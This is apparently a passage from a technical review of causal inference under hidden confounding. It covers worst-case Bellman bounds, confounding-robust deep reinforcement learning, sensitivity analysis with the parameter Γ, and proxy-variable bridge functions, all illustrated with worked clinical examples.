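R(s, x) is the average reward in the records and T(s, x, s′) is the recorded probability of moving to state s′. A reward tomorrow counts γ times as much as one today, and a is the lowest possible reward. The first bracket is the ordinary Bellman equation, weighted by how often the recorded decision-maker took action x in that state. The second bracket covers the rest of the time, when the records contain no evidence about x, so it uses the lowest reward followed by a move to the worst state. Replacing a with the highest reward b and the minimum with a maximum gives the highest possible value.

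Suppose patients are either well or ill each day, and the reward is 1 if they can work and 0 if not. An analyst wants to evaluate the policy of giving everyone a pill every day, counting all days equally (γ = 1). The records show:

| State | Received the pill | Of those, worked | Of those, well the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Ill | 50% | 20% | 40% |

For a single day, the equation reduces to the natural bounds. A patient who is well works with probability between 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92. A patient who is ill works with probability between 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.10 + 0.5 = 0.60. Another iteration of the equation adds a second day. For a patient who starts out well, the expected number of working days is at least

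0.8 × [0.9 + 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.10] + 0.2 × [0 + 0.10] = 1.27

and at most

0.8 × [0.9 + 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.60] + 0.2 × [1 + 0.92] = 1.81

Further iterations give longer horizons:

| Days | Fewest working days | Most working days | Width per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.81 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 88.8 | 0.52 |

The range widens faster than the horizon lengthens, because each unrecorded action may also put the patient in a worse state for the days that follow. Here the width per day levels off at about 0.53, since ill patients can get better. Permanent damage widens the range further. Suppose 90% of well patients received the pill each day, all of them worked and stayed well, and illness lasts for life. The equation's lower bound is then 0.9 working days out of 1, but only 5.9 out of 10 and 9.0 out of 100. In the worst case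 that fits those records, doctors withheld the pill from exactly the patients it would have made permanently ill.

Zhang and Bareinboim state that the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. But the bounds assume that the hidden causes are drawn anew at each step, and they can fail if one cause persists, such as a patient's lifelong frailty. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves that when hidden causes carry over from step to step, the unavoidable error can grow at least in proportion to the number of steps.

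### Algorithms that learn the bounds

Solving the equation directly requires a table of every state and action. Zhang and Bareinboim offer two algorithms that update the bounds one record at a time. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, a record in which the decision-maker took that action contributes its actual reward and next state. Any other record contributes the lowest reward and the worst state. A share P(x | s) of the records in state s match the policy's action x, so the averages converge to the solution of the equation. The algorithms also use eligibility traces, weights that fade with the time since each state was last visited, so that each new reward updates the estimates for all recent states.

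A test of the algorithms used a simulated grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal, losing a point at each step, while a changing wind pushes it. The recorded agent could sense the wind, but the records omit it. In the top-left corner, the agent moved right when the wind blew south, and so ended up diagonally closer to the goal. A learner that ignores the unrecorded wind will conclude that moving right causes the diagonal move. With 50,000 recorded steps, three standard methods gave wrong values for the policy being evaluated, while the new bounds contained the true values. The bounds also held when the recorded agent followed a fixed route, which violates the overlap condition.

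*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies the lower bound to twelve Atari video games. It modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each possible move from the image on the screen. The modified version, Causal DQN, updates its estimates for all the moves at each recorded step. The estimate for the move that the recorded player made gets the usual update, and the estimate for every other move is updated using the lowest reward plus the value of the worst state found by sampling.

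To create the confounding, they took a strong trained player that sees the whole screen and masked part of it for the learner. In Pong, they hid the score and the opponent's paddle. The recorded player tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the records than they are. The table gives average scores after a million steps of training:

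| Game | Hidden from the learner | Recorded player | Ordinary DQN, same player's records | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent's paddle, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | The gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |

On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the recorded player's score, Causal DQN averaged 1.04 over the twelve games. An ordinary DQN trained on the recorded player's moves averaged 0.10, one with a memory averaged 0.09, and one that learned by playing the masked game averaged 0.13.

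The gap is large, but factors other than confounding could explain it. The baselines had barely begun to learn. Li and colleagues note that the DQN that played for itself usually started to improve after about three million steps. In half of the games they hid only the score and the remaining lives, which should have little effect on what happens next. The worst-case rule also steers the learner away from moves that the recorded player rarely made, which can help even without a hidden confounder. All the baselines were ordinary DQNs, so the tests cannot separate these explanations. The training data also included some random moves, which carry no confounding, because the detailed version of the algorithm mixes them into the recording. The theorem behind the bound does not strictly cover these games, because an opponent's paddle position depends on where the paddle was in the previous frame.

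With a different and mostly stronger recorded player, the average was 0.55. In Boxing, that player fought in the hidden half of the ring, and Causal DQN scored −17, compared with the player's 100. When Li and colleagues hid the left half instead, Causal DQN scored 100.

An upper bound on the value of each state is useful to a learner that can still experiment, because it shows which states might be good. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use such a bound to train simulated robots. They guide learning with reward shaping, which here adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where φ is the upper bound learned from the records. Over a long run these added terms cancel, apart from −φ at the starting state, which no policy can change. A poor estimate of φ can therefore slow learning but cannot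 change which policy is best.

This matters because their estimate of the bound is rough. Actions and states are continuous, so the method replaces probabilities with densities and looks for the best nearby state rather than the best of all. To create confounding, they deleted sensor readings from records made by agents that had them. They then trained a standard learner, soft actor-critic, without those readings in 18 settings. The figures are relative to the same learner without shaping:

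| Method | Average of the middle half of results | Average of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping with the causal upper bound | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| Shaping with T-REX, which ignores confounding | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Shaping with CQL, which ignores confounding | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| No shaping, but with a memory | 0.88 | 1.93 |

The typical gain from shaping is modest. Its best case was a hopping robot that could not sense its thigh angle. The robot's score rose from 1,450 to 2,762, though the standard deviations were 1,123 and 836. When all the robot's joint positions were hidden, shaping did not help (304 without it, 305 with it). In some settings a memory helped far more, perhaps because the robot could infer the missing reading from its recent movements. A simulated cheetah that could not sense its forward speed scored 896 without shaping, 1,103 with it and 7,939 with a memory.

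### Records from several decision-makers

The width of the natural bounds depends only on how often the decision-maker took each action. Azizi, Boeken and colleagues point out in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* that with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the widths in each state always add up to K − 1. Taking one action more often therefore narrows its range and widens the other ranges by the same total.

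Records from several decision-makers avoid this trade-off, provided that the hidden causes have the same distribution for all of them. Azizi and colleagues intersect the bounds for each reward and each transition, as Manski does with the three clinicians. Suppose two more doctors work at the clinic:

| Doctor | Gives treatment 1 to | Range for treatment 0 | Range for treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
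| Original | Youngest 80% | 0 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Second | Oldest 10% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 |
| Third | Youngest 95% | 0 to 0.95 | 0.3 to 0.35 |
| All three | | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.35 |

Treatment 0 is now better by between 5 and 20 points, although nobody recorded the patients' ages and no doctor chose treatments at random. The most useful records come from doctors with strong and opposite habits. If two doctors mostly agree, the second doctor's records would add little to the first's, even if both are excellent.

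Azizi and colleagues prove that the combined range can be made as narrow as one likes, but their proof covers only an example with two actions and a single decision. In three small simulated tasks, a learner that started from the bounds lost less reward while experimenting than one that started from nothing, and records from contrasting policies helped more than records from two similar, good policies. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the bounds as exact, which requires many records.

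### Are the bounds too wide to act on?

The complaint that such ranges are too wide to be useful is older than the causal version of the problem. Manski recounts that in 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed allowing for the worst case when people fail to answer a survey, and that in 1977 Cochran judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. Manski answers that a wide range is an accurate report of what the data and credible assumptions establish. A researcher can always narrow the range by making stronger assumptions, but this makes the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

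A doctor still has to choose a treatment, and a range alone is not enough to decide which. One rule is to choose the action with the highest lower bound. In the clinic, this means choosing treatment 1, which is guaranteed to cure 30%, over treatment 0, which might cure nobody. The guarantee is correct, but treatment 0 would have cured 40%. Manski favours another rule, minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible loss from not having made the best choice. Treatment 0 could be up to 50 percentage points worse or better than treatment 1, so giving everyone the same treatment risks a loss of 50 points. Giving each treatment to half the patients limits the loss to 25 points.

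The lower bound can also rank whole policies, which is how Causal DQN chooses its moves. In the shop, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the causal Bellman equation gives:

| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only when the stock is full | 0.1 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Buy only when the stock is empty | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The lower bound favours buying when the stock is empty, even though that policy is much worse, because the manager usually did that and the records contain more evidence about it. Ranking policies by their lower bounds favours those close to the recorded one and can miss a far better policy that the decision-maker seldom tried.

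The lower bound also cannot exceed the manager's own total of 1, because in one process that fits the shop's records, actions make no difference and every policy earns that total. The same argument applies to any confounded Markov decision process with fresh hidden causes. So a worst-case bound from a single decision-maker's records cannot prove that a new policy would outperform that decision-maker. It can still give a minimum for the new policy's performance when someone has to replace the decision-maker anyway, for instance with a robot that has fewer sensors.

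Ignoring a hidden confounder can lead to worse decisions than using bounds on the effect. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) simulated 12,000 patients with an instrument and increased the strength of the hidden confounding. Treatment rules based on regression or weighting deteriorated quickly, whereas rules learned from the bounds stayed close to the best possible worst-case rule. Even that rule gradually became less accurate, because stronger confounding widened the bounds. Analysts who cannot run an experiment or find an instrument can narrow the range of possible effects by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden cause influences the choice of action.

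## How strong would hidden confounding have to be to overturn a result?

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes that a hidden cause shifts people's chances of treatment by at most a given amount, works out the range of effects this allows, and raises the amount until the conclusion no longer holds. Bounds that assume nothing about the hidden cause must allow for one that completely determines who is treated, which few hidden causes do.

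### From smoking to the odds of treatment

In 1958 R. A. Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might make people both smoke and develop lung cancer. In the first formal sensitivity analysis, a 1959 reply to Fisher, Cornfield and colleagues concluded that if smoking were harmless, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers (recounted in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*).

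Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a certain gene, and only carriers fall ill, the gene alone produces that ratio. If some non-carriers fall ill too, the ratio drops below nine, so the gene would have to be even more unevenly spread between the two groups to explain it. Few people thought a gene could be so closely tied to smoking, so the calculation strengthened the case against cigarettes.

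Other findings were more fragile. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large trial of beta carotene found 18% more lung cancer among the men who took it (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%). Zhao and colleagues think confounding is the most likely reason for the disagreement, since people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off.

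Paul Rosenbaum extended Cornfield's idea by assuming that the odds of treatment (the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it) differ by at most a factor Γ between two people with the same recorded characteristics. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, instead limits how far a person's odds given both the recorded characteristics and the hidden variable can differ from the odds given the recorded characteristics alone. If a hidden cause doubles some people's odds and halves others', Γ is 2 in Tan's model and 4 in Rosenbaum's.

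### From Γ to a range of weights

Let p be the recorded probability that a patient receives the treatment, and q the true probability given the hidden variable. The marginal sensitivity model assumes:

1/Γ ≤ [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Γ

Inverse-probability weighting needs the true weight 1/q, but the analyst knows only 1/p. Since (1 − q)/q equals 1/q − 1, the assumption keeps 1/q − 1 within a factor Γ of 1/p − 1:

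1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ ≤ 1/q ≤ 1 + Γ(1/p − 1)

The 1 at the start of each limit stands for the patient. The rest, which is the only uncertain part, stands for the people on other treatments whom this patient represents. The weights in each treatment group must also add up to the total number of patients. When Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding and both limits equal 1/p.

In the clinic from the first section, 800 of 1,000 patients received treatment 1 and 300 of them recovered. Their recorded weight is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and Γ = 2 allows anything from 1.125 to 1.5. The recovery rate is lowest when each of the 300 has a weight of 1.125, which makes 337.5 recoveries per 1,000. The other 500 patients then need a weight of 1.325 each to bring the total to 1,000, which is allowed. The rate is highest when those 500 have a weight of 1.125 each, which leaves 437.5 for the patients who recovered. The recovery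 rate under treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.3375 to 0.4375.

For treatment 0, the recorded weight is 5 and the allowed range is 3 to 9. None of the 200 patients given this treatment recovered, so the estimated recovery rate is 0 whatever the weights. The true rates are 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 0. Neither estimated range contains the true rate, and someone relying on the analysis would confidently choose treatment 1, which is worse.

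The assumption failed because age fully determined this doctor's choice. Every patient who would have recovered on treatment 0 was below 0.4 on the age scale, so their true odds of receiving it were 0. The recorded odds were 0.25, and no finite Γ allows that difference. The range for treatment 0 therefore stays at exactly 0 for every finite Γ and widens to the assumption-free 0 to 0.8 only when the analyst drops the limit. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) proposes a version of the model in which a share of patients can have a true probability of 0 or 1.

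The model does describe the less rigid doctor, who followed the same rule for nine patients in ten and did the opposite for the tenth. With age missing from the file, 40 of 260 patients recovered on treatment 0 and 270 of 740 on treatment 1. The same calculation gives:

| Γ | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.097 to 0.268 | 0.317 to 0.447 |
| 2.4 | 0.087 to 0.313 | 0.310 to 0.461 |
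| 3.2 | 0.076 to 0.404 | 0.300 to 0.478 |

Treatment 1 looks better until Γ reaches about 2.4, where the ranges begin to overlap. The true Γ is about 3.2, because patients who would recover on treatment 0 had odds of 9 to 1 of receiving treatment 1, while the recorded odds were 2.85 to 1 (740 to 260). An analyst who stopped at Γ = 2 would have judged the conclusion robust even though it was wrong.

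### Policies that are safe up to Γ

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use these ranges to choose a policy. For each candidate, their method finds the allowed weights under which the policy compares worst with a baseline the analyst chooses, such as the current standard of care. It then picks the policy whose worst case is best. The baseline's difference from itself is always zero, so the method departs from it only if another policy is estimated to do better under every allowed pattern of confounding. If the true weights lie within the ranges, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

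That guarantee depends on Γ. With the less rigid doctor's file, a baseline of treatment 0 for everyone and Γ = 1.5, the method would move everyone to treatment 1 and calculate a minimum gain of 7 percentage points, but the actual result would be a loss of 10 points.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study of hormone therapy alongside its trial. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and estimated the policies' results from 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, but for women who took hormones they subtracted an invented bonus to represent relief from menopausal symptoms. With a bonus of roughly 0.7 to 1 point, policies from ordinary weighting did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policies did better at moderate values of Γ. With a larger bonus, ordinary weighting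 did better because the robust method treated too few women. The method's advantage here therefore depends on the size of the invented bonus, though ignoring confounding did harm across a range of bonuses.

Kallus and Zhou's ranges are also wider than necessary, because their method divides by the total of the weights instead of requiring that total to equal the number of patients. For the less rigid doctor, their ranges start to overlap at about Γ = 1.8 instead of 2.4. Dorn and Guo derived the sharp bounds in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021). *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) is about learning policies under the same model.

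### When every decision is confounded

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show why long sequences of decisions are harder. In their example, as with the useless daily pill that doctors gave mostly to strong patients, patients who have received more treatments are more likely to have a hidden trait that brings recovery.

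That bias eventually levels off, but the possible error in the weights keeps multiplying. If each decision's weight can be wrong by a factor of 1.2, the product over ten decisions can be wrong by a factor of about 6. With a factor of 2 per decision, the product can be wrong by a factor of 1,024. The bounds soon cover nearly every possible outcome.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore study problems in which a hidden cause influences only one known decision. In an emergency department, doctors may decide on antibiotics using unrecorded impressions, then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The error in the weights enters only once, however many decisions follow.

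A crude bound can be much looser than the data justify. Suppose half of patients receive antibiotics on arrival, 90% of them survive, and Γ is 2 under Rosenbaum's definition, which this paper uses. Dividing every weight by 2 gives a crude lower bound of 45% survival if everyone received antibiotics. But only the survival rate of the untreated half on antibiotics is unknown. Their odds of survival could at worst be half as high as the treated half's, 4.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, which is 82% survival. Averaging this with the treated half's 90% gives a lower bound of 86%. For outcomes that are not yes-or-no, Namkoong and colleagues get their bound from a regression that penalises overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates.

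They tested it on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and up to five decisions. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics more often to patients with better hidden prospects, so ordinary off-policy evaluation exaggerated the benefit. When the true Γ was 5, the new bounds showed that starting antibiotics at once was better up to Γ = 5.6, while the crude bounds showed this only up to 1.75.

The other test used a simulator based on a randomised trial of speech interventions for minimally verbal children with autism. One plan gave children a speech device from the start. The other, adaptive plan began with therapy and added the device after 12 weeks for slow responders. The simulated clinicians chose who received the device partly on unrecorded impressions. When the adaptive plan was worse, ordinary evaluation still ranked it higher, and the new bounds showed that confounding with Γ = 2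 could explain its apparent advantage. When the adaptive plan was better, the new bounds confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2. In a version without confounding, they confirmed it up to Γ = 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the crude bounds.

In both simulations only one decision was confounded, as the method requires, but in real records more than one may be. Namkoong and colleagues leave open the case of two to five confounded decisions. They also found that beyond about ten steps, too few records matched the new policy.

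### Hidden causes without a memory

The weights don't have to multiply like this if the hidden cause takes a new random value at each step, as in the shop. Kallus and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use this assumption to bound a policy's long-run average reward. In the long run under a policy, patients enter each state as often as they leave it. Kallus and Zhou write this balance as equations with unknown weights, limit the weights by Γ, and look for the highest and lowest average reward consistent with the equations and the limits.

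With two states we can do something similar by hand, using the previous section's records of well and ill patients to bound how often patients would be well if everyone took the pill every day. Of every 100 well patients, 80 took the pill, and 72 of those were well the next day. With Γ = 2, between 16 and 19 of the other 20 would have been well had they taken it. Of every 100 ill patients, 50 took the pill, and 20 of those were well the next day. Between 10 and 35 of the other 50 would have been well had they taken it. The pill therefore keeps a well patient well with probability 0.88 to 0.91 and cures an ill one with probability 0.30 to 0.55. In the long run, patients would be well on between 0.30/(0.30 + 0.12) = 71% and 0.55/(0.55 + 0.09) = 86% of days. With no limit on Γ, the range is 42% to 90%.

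Kallus and Zhou tried their method on a two-state random walk in which the true Γ was 3. The bounds for Γ = 3 contained the true average in every version. They also computed bounds for policies on a three-by-three grid with a hidden wind. An exact search works only for problems about this small, so they offer an approximation for larger ones.

*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) extends the approach to large state spaces with a worst-case Bellman equation. Let Y be the reward plus the value of the next state, and let α = p + (1 − p)/Γ. The lowest value of an action is α times the average of Y in the records, plus 1 − α times the average of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes. For well patients on the pill, α is 0.9, and 90% of all patients and 70% of the worst third are well the next day, so the result is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7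 = 0.88, as before. The method uses only regressions, and the bounds are sharp when there are two actions.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou also prove that, under a faithfulness condition, the hidden causes have no memory exactly when the recorded states and actions form an ordinary Markov decision process. Analysts can therefore test the no-memory assumption, though they can't test Γ. If the assumption fails the test, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise collecting better measurements or using another method.

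*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) sets a separate limit on hidden confounding in each period and allows the hidden cause to persist, but covers only treatment sequences fixed in advance. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) drops Γ and limits only how long a hidden cause acts, which suits an acute symptom flare but not chronic frailty. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that, under this limit, the assumption-free bounds for each step combine into sharp bounds for the whole regime. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines a limit on Γ with an instrument and applies the result to Medicaid coverage and emergency-department visits in Oregon.

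### Choosing Γ

Data alone can't reveal hidden confounding, so any dataset is compatible with Γ = 1 (no hidden confounding), and the analyst has to choose Γ using other information. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs.

It is often easier to follow Cornfield and report how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion, then let readers judge whether one that strong is plausible. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) does this for treatments that change over time, to find which part of the follow-up is most vulnerable to hidden confounding.

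Measured variables can help us judge how large Γ might be. Suppose doctors give a drug to 60% of women and 40% of men, and half the patients are women. The odds of treatment are 1.5 for women and 0.67 for men, but if sex is left out of the data they become 1 for everyone. A hidden cause that affected treatment as much as sex would therefore have Γ = 1.5. When Kallus and Zhou left out recorded variables in the Women's Health Initiative one at a time, the odds mostly changed by factors of 0.8 to 1.2, with larger changes for variables such as age. They then plotted how each policy would do if the true Γ differed from the one used in training. A policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. One trained with Γ = 1.14 was safe up to 1.2 and lost little of its benefit if there was less confounding.

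The comparison can't rule out a hidden cause stronger than the measured ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) warns, for a related method, that such benchmarks don't limit the strength of the real confounder unless the analyst assumes that it resembles the measured variables. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the comparison into the definition of Γ, but the result still depends on which measured variables the analyst picks. Hospitals tend to record what they think matters, so we might expect hidden causes to be weaker, but a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient may matter more than anything in the file.

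Benchmarks can also suggest a larger Γ than is needed. For the less rigid doctor, leaving out age changes the odds of treatment for the oldest patients by a factor of 26, but Γ = 3.2 is enough for the ranges to contain the true rates. This is because much of the link between age and the doctor's choice is unrelated to who recovers.

A randomised trial can put a lower limit on Γ. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) estimates this limit as the smallest Γ at which the records are statistically compatible with the trial. If a large trial of the less rigid doctor's patients found that treatment 0 cures 40%, Γ would have to be at least about 3.2. The true Γ could be larger, because strong hidden causes can push the estimate in opposite directions. If their effects cancelled out completely, the records would agree with the trial and the limit would be 1.

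## Can measured proxies stand in for the hidden variable?

A sensitivity analysis requires a judgement about how strong the hidden cause might be. Analysts can sometimes avoid that judgement because their data often include proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about a hidden one. For example, a hospital's records may omit frailty but include a referral letter and a test of hand grip. Adjusting for these proxies as if they were frailty leaves some of the bias, but two proxies of the right kind can be used to remove all of it.

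### Two imperfect reports of frailty

Suppose half of all patients are frail. Doctors can see this, and they give a treatment to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others. The chance of recovery is 50%, plus 20 points on the treatment and minus 40 points for frailty. Treating everyone would therefore cure 50%, and treating nobody would cure 30%. The file omits frailty, but the referral letter (Z) and the grip test (W) each classify 90% of patients correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 records:

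| Treated (X) | Letter says frail (Z) | Patients | Weak grip (W = 1) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,700 | 3,250 | 1,150 |
| Yes | No | 1,300 | 450 | 750 |
| No | Yes | 1,300 | 850 | 290 |
| No | No | 3,700 | 450 | 1,810 |

In the raw records, 38% of treated patients recover, against 42% of untreated patients, so the treatment looks harmful. Splitting the file by the letter and averaging the two halves gives 44.4% for treated patients and 35.6% for untreated patients. The difference now has the right sign, but it is 8.8 points instead of 20. Splitting by both the letter and the grip test gives 47.1% and 32.9%, which is still about 6 points short. The bias remains because, among patients described as not frail in the letter, 31% of the treated are actually frail, compared with 3% of the untreated.

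### The bridge function

The remedy is to use the two proxies differently. The analyst looks for a function h of the grip test whose average matches the recovery rate in each row of the table:

E[h(W) | z, x] = E[Y | z, x], for every z

For treated patients this gives one equation per letter:

450 h(0) + 3,250 h(1) = 1,150

850 h(0) + 450 h(1) = 750

The solution is h(0) = 0.75 and h(1) = 0.25. Half of all 10,000 patients have a weak grip, so the average of h over everyone is 0.50, the true recovery rate if everyone were treated. The same steps for untreated patients give h(0) = 0.55 and h(1) = 0.05, with an average of 0.30, the true recovery rate if no one were treated.

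Statisticians call h a bridge function. It works because it also matches the recovery rates that the analyst cannot see. Of frail patients, 90% have a weak grip, so their average h is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30, exactly the recovery rate of frail patients on the treatment. For the others it is 0.70, which is also right. Averaging h over the whole population therefore weights the two groups by their true shares:

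E[h(W)] = Σ_u P(u) E[h(W) | u] = Σ_u P(u) E[Y | x, u] = E[Y | do(x)]

Among treated patients, the analyst wants a mixture of the two letter groups in which half the patients are frail. The analyst can't count frail patients but can count weak grips, and so chooses the mixture in which half the patients have a weak grip, as in the whole population. That mixture takes 29% from the group whose letter says "frail" and 71% from the other, and 0.29 × 31.1% + 0.71 × 57.7% is 50%.

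Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved the general result. It requires three conditions:

- Once we know the treatment and the hidden variable, Z tells us nothing more about the outcome. Z may influence the treatment.
- Once we know the hidden variable, W tells us nothing about the treatment or about Z. W may influence the outcome.
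- The proxies are rich enough to reflect every difference in the hidden variable. This condition is called completeness. When all the variables are categories, Z and W each need at least as many categories as U, and they must be associated strongly enough for the equations to have a unique solution.

The analyst does not need to know how accurate either proxy is. Earlier methods required the proxies' error rates, either from outside information or estimated from the data under stronger assumptions.

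Completeness matters because two equations are too few to distinguish three hidden groups. Suppose equal numbers of patients are robust, frail and very frail. Doctors treat 20%, 50% and 80% of these groups, and each proxy flags 10%, 50% and 90% of them. With treatment, 70%, 70% and 10% recover, so 50% would recover if everyone were treated. The equations still have a solution, but it gives an estimate of 53%. This is much closer than the 38% recovery rate among treated patients, though the error is not guaranteed to be this small in general.

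### Assumptions that the file cannot check

Analysts can check whether the proxies are associated with each other, because that involves only measured variables. They cannot check the two independence conditions, which involve the hidden variable. In the example, suppose a nurse copies the grip result from the letter for half the patients. The estimates would become 46% and 34%, but analysts would see nothing unusual in the equations.

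In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020), Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues accept that the conditions can't be tested but argue that they are easier to reason about than the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. The analyst sorts the recorded variables into true common causes of treatment and outcome, treatment-side proxies (Z) and outcome-side proxies (W). In a study of HIV drugs, the number of immune cells in a patient's blood is a treatment-side proxy, because doctors use it to decide whom to treat but it is only a noisy snapshot of the immune system. If the outcome is later mental decline, a questionnaire score for memory and reasoning can be an outcome-side proxy. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) proposes a way to select valid proxies from data, including proxies that affect the outcome.

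The equations can also be ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the records produce large errors in the answer. Suppose each proxy in the frailty example is right only 60% of the time. Among treated patients, 57.1% of those whose letter says "frail" then have a weak grip, against 54.5% of the others. With exact figures the method still gives 50%, but it multiplies one group's recovery rate by 2.75 and the other's by −1.75. If the analyst's estimate of the 57.1% figure is one point too low, the answer becomes 56%, and if it is two points too low, 80%. With 10,000 records, chance typically causes an error of about one point. With the 90% proxies, a one-point error moves the answer by less than 0.2 points.

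Continuous variables make the estimates even less stable, because h is then a whole curve. Analysts either penalise wildly varying solutions (regularisation) or assume a simple form for h. Both make the estimates steadier but can bias them.

When the models are linear, the method takes two regressions. The analyst predicts W from the treatment, Z and the other recorded variables, then regresses the outcome on the treatment, the other variables and the predicted W. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues applied this to 5,735 critically ill patients, of whom 2,184 had a catheter passed into the right side of the heart. Ordinary regression estimated that the catheter reduced survival over the first 30 days by 1.25 days (standard error 0.28), and the proxy method estimated a reduction of 1.80 days (0.43).

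Whether the second figure is closer to the truth depends on the proxies. An algorithm sorted four blood measurements into two groups by how strongly they predicted treatment and survival, without any medical argument. It put carbon dioxide in one group and acidity in the other. Carbon dioxide makes blood more acidic, so the two are probably not independent given the patient's hidden condition.

### Past observations as proxies

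When decisions are made in sequence, the records may already contain proxies. In the earlier example, doctors gave a useless daily pill mostly to strong patients, so patients on it had a good day 82% of the time, although the true rate was 70%.

Now suppose doctors don't start the pill until day 3, and the file records how patients felt on days 1 and 2. Let day 1 be Z and day 2 be W. Among patients who go on to take the pill, 85.1% of those with a good day 1 have a good day 2, and the same share have a good day 3. For those with a bad day 1, both figures are 67.8%. So h(W) = W solves the equations, and its average over all patients is 70%, the right answer.

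This method works because strength is lifelong. If it changed at random every night, day 1 would give no information about day 2, and every solution of the equations would average 82%, the same as the raw comparison. The method therefore requires hidden causes that persist over time, which the worst-case Bellman equations of the previous two sections do not allow.

*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) was the first paper to extend the proxy result to sequences. It studies partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a hidden state drives the rewards and produces a noisy observation at each step. The recorded decision-maker saw the state, but the policy to be evaluated sees only the observations. The method uses the current and previous observations as the two proxies. For each step, it builds a table of how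 often each observation follows each possible previous observation, given the action. It then inverts the table, which amounts to solving the equations for h, and multiplies the results together along every possible history. The method requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and each table must be invertible.

They also show what happens to importance sampling in such a process. In their example, a parameter α sets the size of some rewards and γ discounts later ones. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the recorded policy is worth 0.59 and the new one 0.12, but importance sampling values the new one at 0.62 and so ranks it first. (The paper says this reversal happens when α is large, but its formulas give it when α is below 0.8γ.)

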